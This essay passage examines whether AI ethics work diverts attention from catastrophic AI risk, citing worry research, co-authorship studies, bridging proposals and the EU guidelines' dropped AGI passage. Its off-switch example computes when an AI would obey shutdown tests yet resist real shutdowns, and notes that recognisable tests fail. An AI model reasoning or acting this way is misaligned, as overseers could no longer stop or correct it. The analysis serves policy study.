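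## Does attention to one kind of AI risk take attention from the other?

Ethically Aligned Design could have diluted attention to catastrophic AI risk only if the subjects it covers compete for limited attention, so that a chapter on privacy leaves less for superintelligence. Research suggests that people can start worrying about one risk without worrying less about another, though they may spend less time on the second. Nearly all of this research concerns the general public, and no published study seems to have tested whether reading about the present harms of AI lowers concern about catastrophe.

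### What could run short

One subject takes attention away from another only if total attention is roughly fixed and the growing subject draws from that other subject in particular. An engineer who spends an hour reading about algorithmic bias might otherwise have spent it reading about superintelligence, but more likely would have spent it on something else.

Concern about AI risk has no obvious fixed total, so more concern about one kind need not mean less about the other. The second draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* added five chapters without taking space from the AGI chapter, which also grew. But readers had no more time than before, and the added chapters may have competed with the AGI chapter for their attention.

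Committee time was scarce, but IEEE gave each chapter its own committee, so the people working on personal data took no time from those working on AGI. The chapters did compete for the time of people who worked on more than one, such as Richard Mallah, who served on three of the Initiative's committees.

Whether AI ethics and AI safety compete for research money depends on the donor. If Elon Musk hadn't donated to the Future of Life Institute, he probably wouldn't have funded research on biased lending instead. But a university department with one post to fill has to choose between the two fields. Places on a policy agenda may be the scarcest, since a parliament can debate only so many bills in a session, though one bill can cover several risks.

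Limiting how many risks people may pick can also create competition between them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose the three areas that concerned them most out of 24. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent would have picked each area. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most popular choice, at 26.8 per cent, and 21.6 per cent chose dangerous capabilities. An expert who chose disinformation had one fewer choice left for dangerous capabilities, whatever she thought of either. A standards group with money for only three projects faces the same kind of limit, but a reader of a long guide does not.

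### A limited pool of worry?

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. Elke Weber developed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a strong test of the idea that worry about one threat reduces worry about another. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, questioned the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and in June 2020, during lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked about the future of the world, 55 per cent called climate change the bigger threat and 33 per cent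 chose COVID-19.

Yet people talked about climate change much less. The share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent from March to August 2020. The addition of tweets about Covid explains little of this fall. "Covid" appeared in 1.5 per cent of tweets, and adding those to an unchanged stream of other tweets would have lowered climate's share only to about 0.143 per cent.

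Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

Some researchers disagree. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, a study of Twitter from 2019 to 2021, found that people tweeted less about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, and presents this as support for the original hypothesis. But tweets are better evidence of what people are thinking about than of how worried they are, so a limit on attention alone could also explain the result. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review, calls the evidence mixed and cites research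 in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

Worry may also spread from one subject to another, which is called affect generalisation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of public attitudes, found that people who feared AI may become uncontrollable also tended to be more concerned about misinformation. Anxious people may worry about everything, so this doesn't show that one fear causes the other. But if people had only a fixed amount of worry, those who worried more about one risk would tend to worry less about the other.

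If COVID-19 barely changed concern about climate change, reading a chapter on privacy is unlikely to stop an engineer from worrying about superintelligence, since the chapter competes for attention far less than a pandemic does. However, Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change had become a permanent worry for many people in Britain. Few engineers in 2016 had a settled worry about superintelligence, and a new concern may be easier to push aside.

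### Headlines about extinction

The most direct test involving AI comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 people in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

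Participants in the treatment groups saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and the impact if they happened. The table compares people who read about existential risks with people who read nothing.

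| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
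| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p*-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests and the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four results would look significant by chance even if no headline had any effect.

The headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing it, but did not consistently lower concern about anything else. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which was just short of significance after adjustment. Figures from the third study, which was meant partly to check such results, imply a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the same effect, which excludes a fall that large among its participants. But the two studies were not identical tests, because only the second included British participants.

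Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further and treated the paper as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

The experiments are too limited to settle whether attention to one kind of AI risk takes attention from the other. Participants could give every risk the highest rating, whereas a committee with limited time has to choose which to discuss. They answered questions after reading a few headlines, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of coverage. They were also members of the public, and an engineer's choice of work depends on employers and colleagues as well as on what worries her.

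The dilution reading also depends on the opposite effect, that news of present harms lowers concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi had a group suitable for testing this, the people who read only about immediate risks, but the main text of their article gives no estimate of how those headlines affected concern about existential risk. They published their data and code, so another researcher could look for the effect without running a new experiment.

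Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared warnings of extinction with messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argued that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about the nearer harms. This favours a broad frame if the aim is to interest people in AI risk at all. But someone who becomes more concerned about AI because of her job may still not worry about extinction, or may worry about it less.

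### Separate research communities

Researchers separate AI safety from AI ethics much more sharply in their work than the public does in its worries. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often people in the two fields write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that matched a keyword but were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

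A paper with only safety keywords was counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. Of the papers, 44.6 per cent were pure safety, 45.9 per cent were pure ethics, and only 9.5 per cent were mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field. Based on the other reported shares, the figure would have been about 50 per cent if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

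The divide may be narrower than this suggests. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by their papers, including co-written ones, so each joint paper pushes its co-authors towards the same label. Among authors with two or more papers, 51 per cent had a mixed record.

The links between the fields also depend on few people, but so do links in the network generally. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, compared with 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. About 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other within five co-authorship links, which is less than the 21.5 per cent expected by chance but more than the 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics.

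Even a complete divide between AI safety and AI ethics would not show that one field had taken anything from the other. Suppose 100 safety researchers and 100 ethics researchers never work together, and a foundation pays for 50 new safety posts. Ethics loses half its researchers if the foundation closes 50 ethics posts to pay for them, but loses none if the money is new. A map of co-authorship would show two separate groups in either case. Researchers would need to follow people and grants over time to see whether one field shrank because the other grew.

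The safety category is also much broader than catastrophic risk. In their instructions to the language model, Roytburg and Miller gave a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content as an example of a safety paper. If researchers moved from preventing extinction to work like this, the number of safety papers could stay the same.

### The distraction objection and its mirror image

The usual complaint is that attention to catastrophic risk takes attention from AI ethics, rather than the reverse. Kate Crawford called superintelligence a distraction in 2016, and *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, which is based on interviews, reports a similar worry. One expert thought that vivid stories made AGI easy to talk about but didn't make it the greatest risk.

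*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns the complaint into a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. The second premise is that these effects distract from the harms AI causes today.

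Swoboda and colleagues dispute both premises. They argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment than talk of extinction, and that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy. Politicians also continued to act on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risk. Against the second premise, they argue that attention is not always zero-sum, and that regulating current systems may reduce future risks too. They concede that some trade-offs exist. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

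One of the seven, Risto Uuk, worked for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, but the argument can be judged on its merits. Its best point is that the claim that the two kinds of risk compete for attention needs evidence. Its evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew is weaker, because ChatGPT raised interest in almost everything to do with AI, and interest in ethics might have grown faster still if nobody had mentioned extinction.

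The dilution claim reverses the objection that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. It holds that talk of bias and privacy fills the agenda, lets companies look responsible, and distracts from a catastrophe that has not happened yet. Anyone who argues that attention to existential risk doesn't reduce attention to present harms can't assume the reverse happens, unless they can explain why the two would compete in only one direction.

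One explanation is that the two subjects differ in size, so the same shift in attention takes a larger share from the smaller one. Suppose a committee spends 90 hours on present harms and 10 on catastrophic risk. Moving 5 hours from catastrophic risk to present harms halves the time for catastrophic risk, while moving 5 hours the other way cuts the time for present harms by less than 6 per cent. Newsom's decisions fit this pattern, since he signed the bills on present harms and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. But he vetoed it partly because he feared it would burden companies and hinder innovation, and nothing suggests that the deepfake bills took its place.

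Safety researchers could argue that work on AI ethics takes attention from catastrophic risk, but they seldom do. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the complaints each camp makes about the other. One of the ethics camp's complaints is that existential risk gets an unfair share of money and attention. The safety camp's list has no matching entry, and its main complaint is that the ethics camp dismisses catastrophe without good arguments. The paper traces the dispute over whether resources are zero-sum partly to a disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will see any time spent on it as wasted, even if nobody would have spent that time on bias.

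### Serious and minor risks on one list

A mixed document could also weaken a warning without reducing attention to it. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, studied the effect of listing minor side effects beside severe ones. In one experiment, 804 Americans listened to a real advertisement for an antidepressant. Half heard all 78 seconds, and half heard a version without the three seconds that mentioned three minor side effects. People who heard the full list judged the drug's side effects to be less severe overall.

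They were still listening, and remembered an average of 3.18 of the major side effects, against 2.78 in the other group. Sivanathan and Kakkar's explanation is that people average the items on a list when they should add them up. Two side effects with severity scores of 9 and 7 have an average of 8. Adding two more with scores of 2 makes the drug slightly worse but lowers the average to 5.

The effect also appeared with three other drugs. Across the experiments it averaged 0.285 standard deviations, so a random person who saw only the severe effects would give the higher rating about 58 per cent of the time. It disappeared when Sivanathan and Kakkar printed the severe effects in large, bold red type. In another test, listing the minor effects before or after the severe ones made no significant difference.

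This is the closest experimental evidence about a document like *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE gave superintelligence and consent forms the same layout, much as the plain list did with side effects. The evidence on worry gives little reason to think the privacy chapter made readers care less about superintelligence. But the other chapters may have left them less time for the subject, and the uniform layout may have made AI as a whole look less dangerous than the AGI chapter alone would have.

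That last inference is tentative, because consumers listening to a short advertisement differ greatly from engineers using a guide. Sivanathan and Kakkar also asked about a drug's side effects overall, not about the worst one. An engineer could average the risks and decide that AI is only moderately dangerous, yet still rank superintelligence as its greatest danger. Averaging would matter more to a manager deciding how cautious to be about AI in general than to one deciding which risk to work on first.

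The same habit could also have helped the AGI chapter. Many engineers in 2016 doubted that superintelligence was real, whereas everyone agrees that strokes are. If readers average the credibility of the items on a list as well as their severity, then listing catastrophic risk alongside established subjects such as privacy could make it seem both more believable and less alarming.

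## What have scholars proposed for joining AI ethics and AI safety?

Most proposals for joining AI ethics and AI safety focus on measures that serve both. Such measures let people cooperate without first agreeing on which risks matter most. They do much less to address a danger that only one side takes seriously, as was the case in 2016 with losing control of a superintelligent system.

### A common cause

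In 2016 Baum argued that some actions would address both present and future threats from AI. He expanded on this in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He called the factions "presentists" and "futurists" and thought their dispute was a poor use of attention. He proposed dividing the field instead into "intellectualists", who develop AI out of intellectual interest, and "societalists", who care about its effects on society. Someone who studies biased lending and someone who studies superintelligence would then be on the same side. Baum suggested that presentists and futurists could work together to persuade more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, support technical research that makes both present and future AI safer, and back policies that cover both.

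The IEEE Global Initiative was already a societalist coalition in this sense. Even the angriest reply to its first draft fits Baum's new division better than the old one, since Artificial General Intelligence Inc. complained that the guide's rules would slow academic research. But a coalition has to allocate its pages and money, and Baum's proposal includes no rule for doing so. His three joint projects all help with both kinds of AI. Work on corrigibility might help only with systems that don't exist yet, so societalists could cooperate for years without funding any of it.

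In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh based their case on the problems rather than the people. They called it a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected, and argued that researchers on one have good reasons to take the other seriously. For example, if a video site scores its software by minutes watched, the software may learn to show people ever more extreme material. This is a present social harm, and it results from the kind of badly chosen objective that the AGI committee worried about.

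Two connected problems may still need different remedies. The video site can quickly change its scoring rule, but the AGI committee was thinking about systems that might prevent such a change. Research on the first problem may therefore contribute little to the second.

Even so, the drafts could have done more to connect AI ethics and AI safety. The chapter on embedding values could have added a paragraph on why a machine that had learned all of a household's norms might still resist being switched off. Bristow and colleagues think both camps believe that design flaws built into AI today will be harder to reverse later, and that shared belief would have been a better place to start. The AGI committee had made the same argument with its example from the C language. The committees on privacy and law could have made it too, but it appeared in only one chapter, as if it concerned only superintelligence.

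### What the labels run together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the two camps' labels, "near-term" and "long-term", mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they could be. Each is a matter of degree, and an issue can score high on one and low on another. Häggström would drop the labels because advanced AI may arrive soon, but Prunkl and Whittlestone's objection doesn't depend on when it arrives.

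As an example of the confusion, Prunkl and Whittlestone described how Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom in 2016 by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't depend on when such AI would arrive. They thought the two men really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already, and could have had a more useful argument if each had stated his view on this.

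Sorting research into two groups also hides work that belongs in neither. Biased software in use today could entrench inequality for generations, a long-term effect of near-term technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their research in that area, mainly because others had neglected it.

They do not discuss *Ethically Aligned Design*, but their scheme explains what was wrong with "Future Technology Concerns", the last heading in the 2017 overview. The table roughly places four chapters in that scheme. All except the personal data chapter came under "Future Technology Concerns".

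| Chapter | AI required | Effects | Certainty | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | current | immediate, some lasting | high | widespread loss of privacy |
| Affective computing | mostly current | immediate | fairly high | manipulation of many users |
| Autonomous weapons | current or near | immediate | medium | war |
| AGI | far more advanced | later | low | human extinction |

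Affective computing has more in common with personal data than with AGI. The last row also shows that the book has a chapter on such a doubtful subject because the subject's worst outcome is the worst in the book. In its overview, IEEE signaled the doubt with the word "alleged" but didn't say how bad the outcome could be.

Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that a main cause of the divide between AI ethics and AI safety was the tension between focusing on the most certain problems and focusing on the most extreme ones. They quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. Standards committees also tend to favor the more certain problems, because they write requirements for things that people can test.

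More exact terms would clear up misunderstandings, but they could also expose disagreements that are harder to settle. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention two, neither of which a survey of experts can resolve: whether people alive today have a special claim on us, and whether the worst off should come first. Engineers who thought they disagreed about timing might find that they disagree about these questions of justice.

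In 2023 Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher also distinguished judging a particular risk from the politics of risk. An engineer can accept that AI companies profit from talk of extinction and still ask how likely extinction is. This distinction helps with the argument over motives, but it is less useful to a committee that has to judge the risks and decide whose concerns to fund at the same meeting.

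### One measure, different reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, assumed that some disagreements will last. They borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people back the same measure for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had used the term for cases such as judges who agree on a ruling but not on the theory behind it. Stix and Maas proposed that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety could likewise support selected policies together while keeping their own views of why those policies matter. They did not want the two communities to merge. They also conceded that such agreements can be brittle or vaguely worded, and may be only a stopgap.

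They don't mention the guide either, although the layout of its drafts would have suited their idea. Each issue had a background section and a set of recommendations, so two committees could have endorsed the same recommendation and written separate backgrounds to it. Instead, each committee made its own recommendations for its own reasons, and the AGI committee never had to write one that the committee on personal data would also endorse.

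The 2019 edition came closer to a shared measure with its principle of human control, which people in both AI ethics and AI safety could accept. But the principle was vague, and because the edition no longer included the safety committee's reasons, readers had to interpret it using whatever reasons they knew.

### A worked example: the off switch

If a working group wanted a rule that people must be able to shut an AI system down, the AI ethics and AI safety camps would both support it, but for different purposes.

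| | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the switch | staff who can act for the people affected | operators, who may be the last check on the system |
| What has to stop | the harmful decisions, with the rest of the service running | the system, its copies and anything it has set in motion |
| What might prevent it | an employer who discourages staff from using the switch | a system with an incentive to avoid shutdown |
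| Worst case | harm continues because nobody with authority wants to stop it | nobody can stop the system |

The group agrees on one sentence: "An authorised person must be able to stop the system at any time, and the operator must test this every year."

Suppose a city uses software to decide housing benefits, and it wrongly cuts off 400 people. The city complies with the rule because a manager could stop the software. But she sees no reason to, since spending is down, and she knows that stopping it would delay payments to 20,000 others. The 400 can't stop it themselves and have no right to ask her to, so the agreed sentence doesn't cover the ethics side's worst case. To fix this, the group would have to add a right of appeal and a way to suspend individual decisions.

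The safety side's worst case is harder to cover. An annual test shows that the system stops when somebody tests it. A capable system might obey every test and resist a real shutdown, and a little arithmetic shows when that would pay. Suppose it gains 10 points if it resists a real shutdown and finishes its task, and loses 100 if it resists a test, because its developers then retrain it. If it obeys, it gets nothing either way. Let *q* be the probability that a given order is real. Resisting pays if

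10*q* > 100(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* has to be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. As long as the system can't tell tests from real orders, and more than one order in eleven is a test, it does better to obey.

The result depends on how much the system stands to gain. If a successful escape is worth 10,000 points, the system does better by resisting whenever *q* is above about 1 per cent, so more than 99 per cent of shutdown orders would have to be tests. Testing is therefore least useful where the stakes are highest. If the system can recognise a test, for example because tests come once a year on a date in its own calendar, the number of tests makes no difference.

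The safety side would at least want unannounced tests that look exactly like real shutdowns. In the benefits office, that means cutting off a live service that thousands of people depend on, which the ethics side has good reason to oppose. Both sides could sign the original sentence because it was too vague to raise this conflict. Stix and Maas warned about this kind of brittleness. The working group would do better to ask each side, before anybody signs, to write down its worst case and check whether the sentence covers it.

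Transparency similarly serves different needs in the two fields. Roytburg and Miller pair it with interpretability research in AI safety, since both deal with systems whose workings people cannot see. Someone refused a loan needs a reason they can challenge, while a safety researcher needs to know whether the system's stated reason actually produced the decision. A bank could comply with a rule on explanations by giving every applicant a clear reason, even if nobody knew whether the reasons were true.

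### A wider meaning of "safety"

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, propose joining the fields by broadening the meaning of AI safety. They argue that tying the term to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extreme predictions against safety measures in general. They would treat AI safety as another branch of technological safety, like aircraft or drug safety.

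Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's evidence is a review of the literature up to 1 November 2023. They found 2,666 papers by searching two databases and another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers, then screened these down to 383. They sorted the remaining papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with "undesirable behavior", which included corrigibility and the existential risk from superintelligence.

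Much of what the AGI committee wrote about would count as ordinary safety research under this scheme. Changed conditions, unsafe exploration and goals that don't match human preferences each fall into a larger group than corrigibility does. Committee members also helped write at least three of the 11 papers that the search started from, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. An editor in 2017 could have used this to present the chapter as part of a normal engineering subject.

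The review is better evidence of what researchers publish than of what they should work on. The search terms included any word beginning with "robust", which brings in many papers on classifying noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out forums such as LessWrong and most work without peer review, and they acknowledge that much AI safety discussion takes place there. Existential risk would probably have had a larger share of the results if they had included these sources. They also did not test whether talk of extinction turns people against safety measures, the claim that matters most for the legitimacy reading.

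They write that they don't want to diminish the importance of existential risk. But a standards body that set its priorities by their findings would put corrigibility last, and the off-switch example suggests that ordinary testing doesn't cover corrigibility. The wider definition could attract more readers to the subject and still leave the least space for its hardest part. That had already happened in 2017, when the AGI chapter became more relevant to its readers' daily work but its share of the guide fell by half.

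### Making people work together

Roytburg and Miller propose changes in how researchers work to bridge the divide between the two fields' research networks. They want benchmarks that test for both safety and ethics failures. For example, a model might have to withstand attempts to get round its safeguards and also treat different groups of people fairly. They want conferences to hold joint sessions that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. They also think the fields should share methods. Safety researchers' tools for examining the inside of a model could help ethicists audit it for bias, and ethicists' experience of involving the public in design could help safety researchers find out which human values a system should follow.

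A joint benchmark can only include what people know how to measure. They can test fairness and resistance to misuse on existing models, but they have no equally direct test of whether a far more capable system would accept shutdown. A developer whose model passed could call it both safe and ethical, even though the benchmark had not covered the AGI committee's main worry.

Their proposal on co-authorship would have changed the guide more. The IEEE drafts had one publisher and one set of editors, and Bourgon sat on both the AGI committee and the committee on embedding values, but no two committees wrote a chapter together. If those two had been required to write one together, they would probably have noticed that they were using "alignment" in different senses. Roytburg and Miller found the same separation at the conference they were writing for, which exists to unite the two fields but still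 tends to put them in separate tracks.

They also report a complaint that AI ethics work produces advice too vague for engineers to build into a system. The complaint applies at least as well to the guide's safety advice on corrigibility.

Bristow and colleagues propose that institutions could settle differences over priorities by assigning different concerns to different teams. Of all these proposals, this is the closest to what the Initiative did. Neither they nor Roytburg and Miller nor Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh discuss *Ethically Aligned Design* in their main text. Its history suggests that a team protects its subject only if the institution has to publish or act on the team's work, since IEEE gave AGI a team and then published the final book without that team's chapter.

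### The case for keeping the fields apart

Some people reject any attempt to bridge AI ethics and AI safety. Bristow and colleagues believe they are a minority, but withhold the references to protect individuals, so readers can't check. Their paper does contain material for a good argument against bridging the fields. Critics on the ethics side hold that talk of existential risk helps AI companies recruit staff, attract investment and steer regulation. If they are right, a joint document lends those companies the credibility of people who want to restrain them. Safety researchers can find a different reason to keep the fields apart in Yampolskiy and Fox's call for a separate science of safety engineering.

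The two fields also need different standards of evidence. Researchers who study biased lending can wait for data, but those who study loss of control may not get any until it is too late to use it. If a review demands mature, tested advice from every chapter, the speculative chapter will fail, as may have happened with the AGI chapter.

Separation would also spare the two camps from ranking their concerns. According to Bristow and colleagues, safety research mainly has the utilitarian aim of protecting as many people as possible, including future generations, while AI ethics gives priority to those who already bear most of the burdens. There is no agreed way to weigh these aims against each other, so a joint committee has to bargain. Two committees with their own budgets and publications could avoid bargaining, but whoever sets the budgets would still have to make the same choice, less visibly.

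One problem with this view is that engineers would still have to build a single off switch that meets both fields' requirements. If ethicists and safety researchers wrote those requirements separately, the benefits office might receive one order to test shutdowns without warning and another never to interrupt payments, with nobody responsible for reconciling them. Separate documents also leave gaps. Roytburg and Miller complain that international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics doesn't deal with long-term catastrophic risk.

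Separation could still work if AI ethics and AI safety shared the few rules that apply to the same equipment but kept their own reasons, reviewers and deadlines. For *Ethically Aligned Design*, that would have meant a short common section on matters such as shutdown and transparency, and a separate volume on AGI that IEEE could judge as a research agenda. The AGI committee would have needed an organisation willing to publish that volume, and in 2016 it would have had trouble finding one with the IEEE's standing.

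## What happened to catastrophic risk in later joint efforts?

Two weeks after the IEEE launched the 2019 edition without its AGI chapter, a European expert group published guidelines with most of a passage on the same subject removed. Governments later included catastrophic risk in one joint declaration, dropped it from another, and made it part of the duties of the largest AI developers. Most of these texts also covered present harms, so combining the two cannot by itself explain why some kept catastrophic risk and others reduced or removed it.

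### The passage that shrank in Brussels

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and gave the 52 members nine months to write ethics guidelines. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed five "critical concerns". The first four were identifying people without their consent, machines that people mistake for humans, the scoring of citizens, and autonomous weapons. The last, "potential longer-term concerns", covered AI that might be conscious, AI that might make its own moral judgements, and AGI that could improve itself without supervision.

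The members had not agreed on how worrying any of the five was. They marked only the longer-term passage as "highly controversial" and asked the public for comments on it.

The group argued that such scenarios might be very unlikely but could cause very great harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten million people, for example, has the same expected toll as the certain death of ten thousand. But the group added in a footnote that nobody can compute the probability of a "black swan", an event so rare that people may never have observed it. The expected toll can't be calculated without a probability, so the group advised in the draft spending money on reducing the uncertainty.

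In another footnote, the European group explained that an AGI that designs its own successor might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had built them in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived each redesign. If, to use an invented figure, each redesign had a 99 per cent chance of preserving them, the chance that they survived 50 redesigns would be about 61 per cent. The IEEE's committee had worried mainly about objectives that were wrong from the start. The European concern was more alarming in one way, since careful design would not be enough, but it applied only to a technology that the group placed in the "very distant future".

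The final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* appeared on 8 April 2019 with a shorter passage.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | last concern in the first chapter | last concern, after the third and final chapter |
| AGI | in the main text, with a footnote on how it could go wrong | in a footnote, which adds that many people think it unrealistic |
| Probability | perhaps "very low" | uncertain |
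| Possible harm | "very high" in some cases | "high-impact" |
| Advice | invest in reducing the uncertainty | assess the subject regularly |

The group kept the idea that long-term risks deserve attention but removed the explanation of what they might be. An engineer who read only the main text in 2019 would not have known that the passage was about superintelligence.

In July 2020 the group released a self-assessment checklist that, according to the European Commission, helps developers put the guidelines' seven key requirements into practice. These include human oversight and technical robustness. In its new position, the passage on longer-term concerns was outside the requirements, so there was no obvious way for it to be included in the checklist.

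### Who wanted it out

The journalists Klöver and Fanta give the most detailed account of the dispute in *No red lines*, based on interviews with members of the group. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, told them that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed red lines that included citizen scoring and research on autonomous weapons. Industry representatives then pressed for the term to be removed, and it was. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 26 of the 52 members came from companies or their lobbying associations, and only four were experts in ethics.

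But the opponents of the long-term passage whom Klöver and Fanta named, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, were not from industry. Both had reportedly threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Klöver and Fanta's article does not quote either of them or give their reasons. It also says the section had "disappeared completely", but a short paragraph remained.

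Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, gives another inside view, though she coordinated the group for the Commission and so had some reason to defend how it worked. She reports that members argued most about AGI and artificial moral agents, which they debated until the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they disagreed about whether AGI was one, and the split was often not between industry and everyone else. The more than 500 people and organisations that commented on the draft were just as divided, and Smuha called AGI the "most blatant example" of their conflicting advice.

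Her account is compatible with Klöver and Fanta's. Industry may have removed the red lines, while most of the passage on AGI may have been cut because academics disagreed. Their disagreement would then be an example of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety within a single committee.

Smuha argued that no set of members could impose its views on the others, because the group adopted its text by consensus. Consensus also makes it easy to block a contested passage. If each of 52 members independently has a 3 per cent chance of finding a passage intolerable, the chance that none of them does is only about 21 per cent, although a majority vote would almost certainly approve it. The group's rules did allow a vote if consensus failed, and let members publish a dissent, but all 52 signed. Supporters of a contested passage could also have refused to sign without it, but they would have risked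 losing a document they thought was mostly good.

Metzinger's complaints are better evidence that the guidelines were weakened generally than that attention to catastrophic risk was diluted. On 19 March 2019, the last day of the group's last meeting, Metzinger (2019) had a slide for a European Parliament panel stating that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". In an op-ed that April, he wrote that the "genuine normative substance" had gone from the passages on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. Häggström (2019) quoted the op-ed with approval in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. He had helped Metzinger prepare some text for the guidelines, but none of it reached the final version.

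If blending ethics with safety diluted attention to catastrophic risk, we would expect familiar subjects to gain at the expense of this more speculative one. But the Brussels guidelines also lost their firm language on citizen scoring and facial recognition. Metzinger also wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", in an extract republished as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. That claim is too strong, because the text still had a paragraph on them. Even so, he told Times Higher Education that the guidelines were the "best thing we have on the planet right now".

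People concerned with long-term risk were represented in the EU group. According to CSER's *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019), CSER co-founder Jaan Tallinn was a member, and two CSER researchers advised the group. People from safety organisations had also taken part in the IEEE's work from the beginning, but its final text still left out long-term risk.

The guidelines did not bind developers. The Commission had asked for voluntary guidance, and Smuha pointed out that expert groups have no power to make law. But in its June 2019 policy recommendations, the same group asked the EU to consider binding rules for the critical concerns.

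### What the Europeans took from the IEEE

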